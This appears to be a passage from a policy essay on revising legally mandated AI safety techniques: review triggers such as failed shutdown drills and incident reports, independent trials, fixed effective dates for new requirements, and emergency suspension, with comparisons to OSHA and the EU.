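Scheduled reviews alone are not enough, because a technique can fail the week after one. The law can also list events that require the agency to review the technique again and respond publicly within a set time.

Failed drills are the easiest to count. Suppose ten companies each hold four shutdown drills a year, and the legislature accepted a failure rate of 5 percent. About two of the 40 drills should fail. If the law requires a review when six or more fail, chance alone would trigger a review in about 1.4 percent of years. If the true failure rate had risen to 20 percent, the same threshold would trigger a review in about 84 percent of years. These figures assume that the drills are independent, so several failures caused by one cloud provider's outage should count as one.

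Incident reports should first be sorted by whether the company was complying with the rule when the harm occurred. If it wasn't, the problem may be enforcement, but if it was, the rule itself is suspect and even one serious case should start a review. Reports must therefore state which required measures were working at the time.

Trials showing that a new method works better than the required one should be enough to justify revising the mandate. Someone other than the new method's seller should run the trials on more than one developer's systems and test both methods on the same planted faults or attacks. The agency should have to answer anyone who submits such results. OSHA received 23 petitions for emergency standards and generally denied them, though it used the information in setting its priorities.

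### Keeping the rules predictable

Frequent changes to a mandate also have drawbacks. A company that expects next year's rule to differ will put off buying equipment, and a small company may spend more on reading the rules than on safety.

Much of this cost comes from forcing companies to change, so a law can permit new methods quickly but wait longer before requiring them. An agency could approve an alternative at any time, because nobody would have to adopt it. It could let new requirements take effect only on one fixed date every two years, with at least twelve months' notice, and accept the old method for a further year. Companies that had just paid for the old method would get some use out of it, and the extra year would end on a known date, unlike the EU's exemption for unchanged systems.

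The ordinary procedure for revising a mandate needs an exception for emergencies. If a required technique turns out to be dangerous, the agency should be able to suspend the requirement the same day. Any new duty it imposes in an emergency should expire after a year unless the agency confirms it through the ordinary procedure. OSHA's six-month limit for replacing an emergency standard with a permanent one proved too short, and an agency that knows it can't finish in time may not issue an emergency rule at all.
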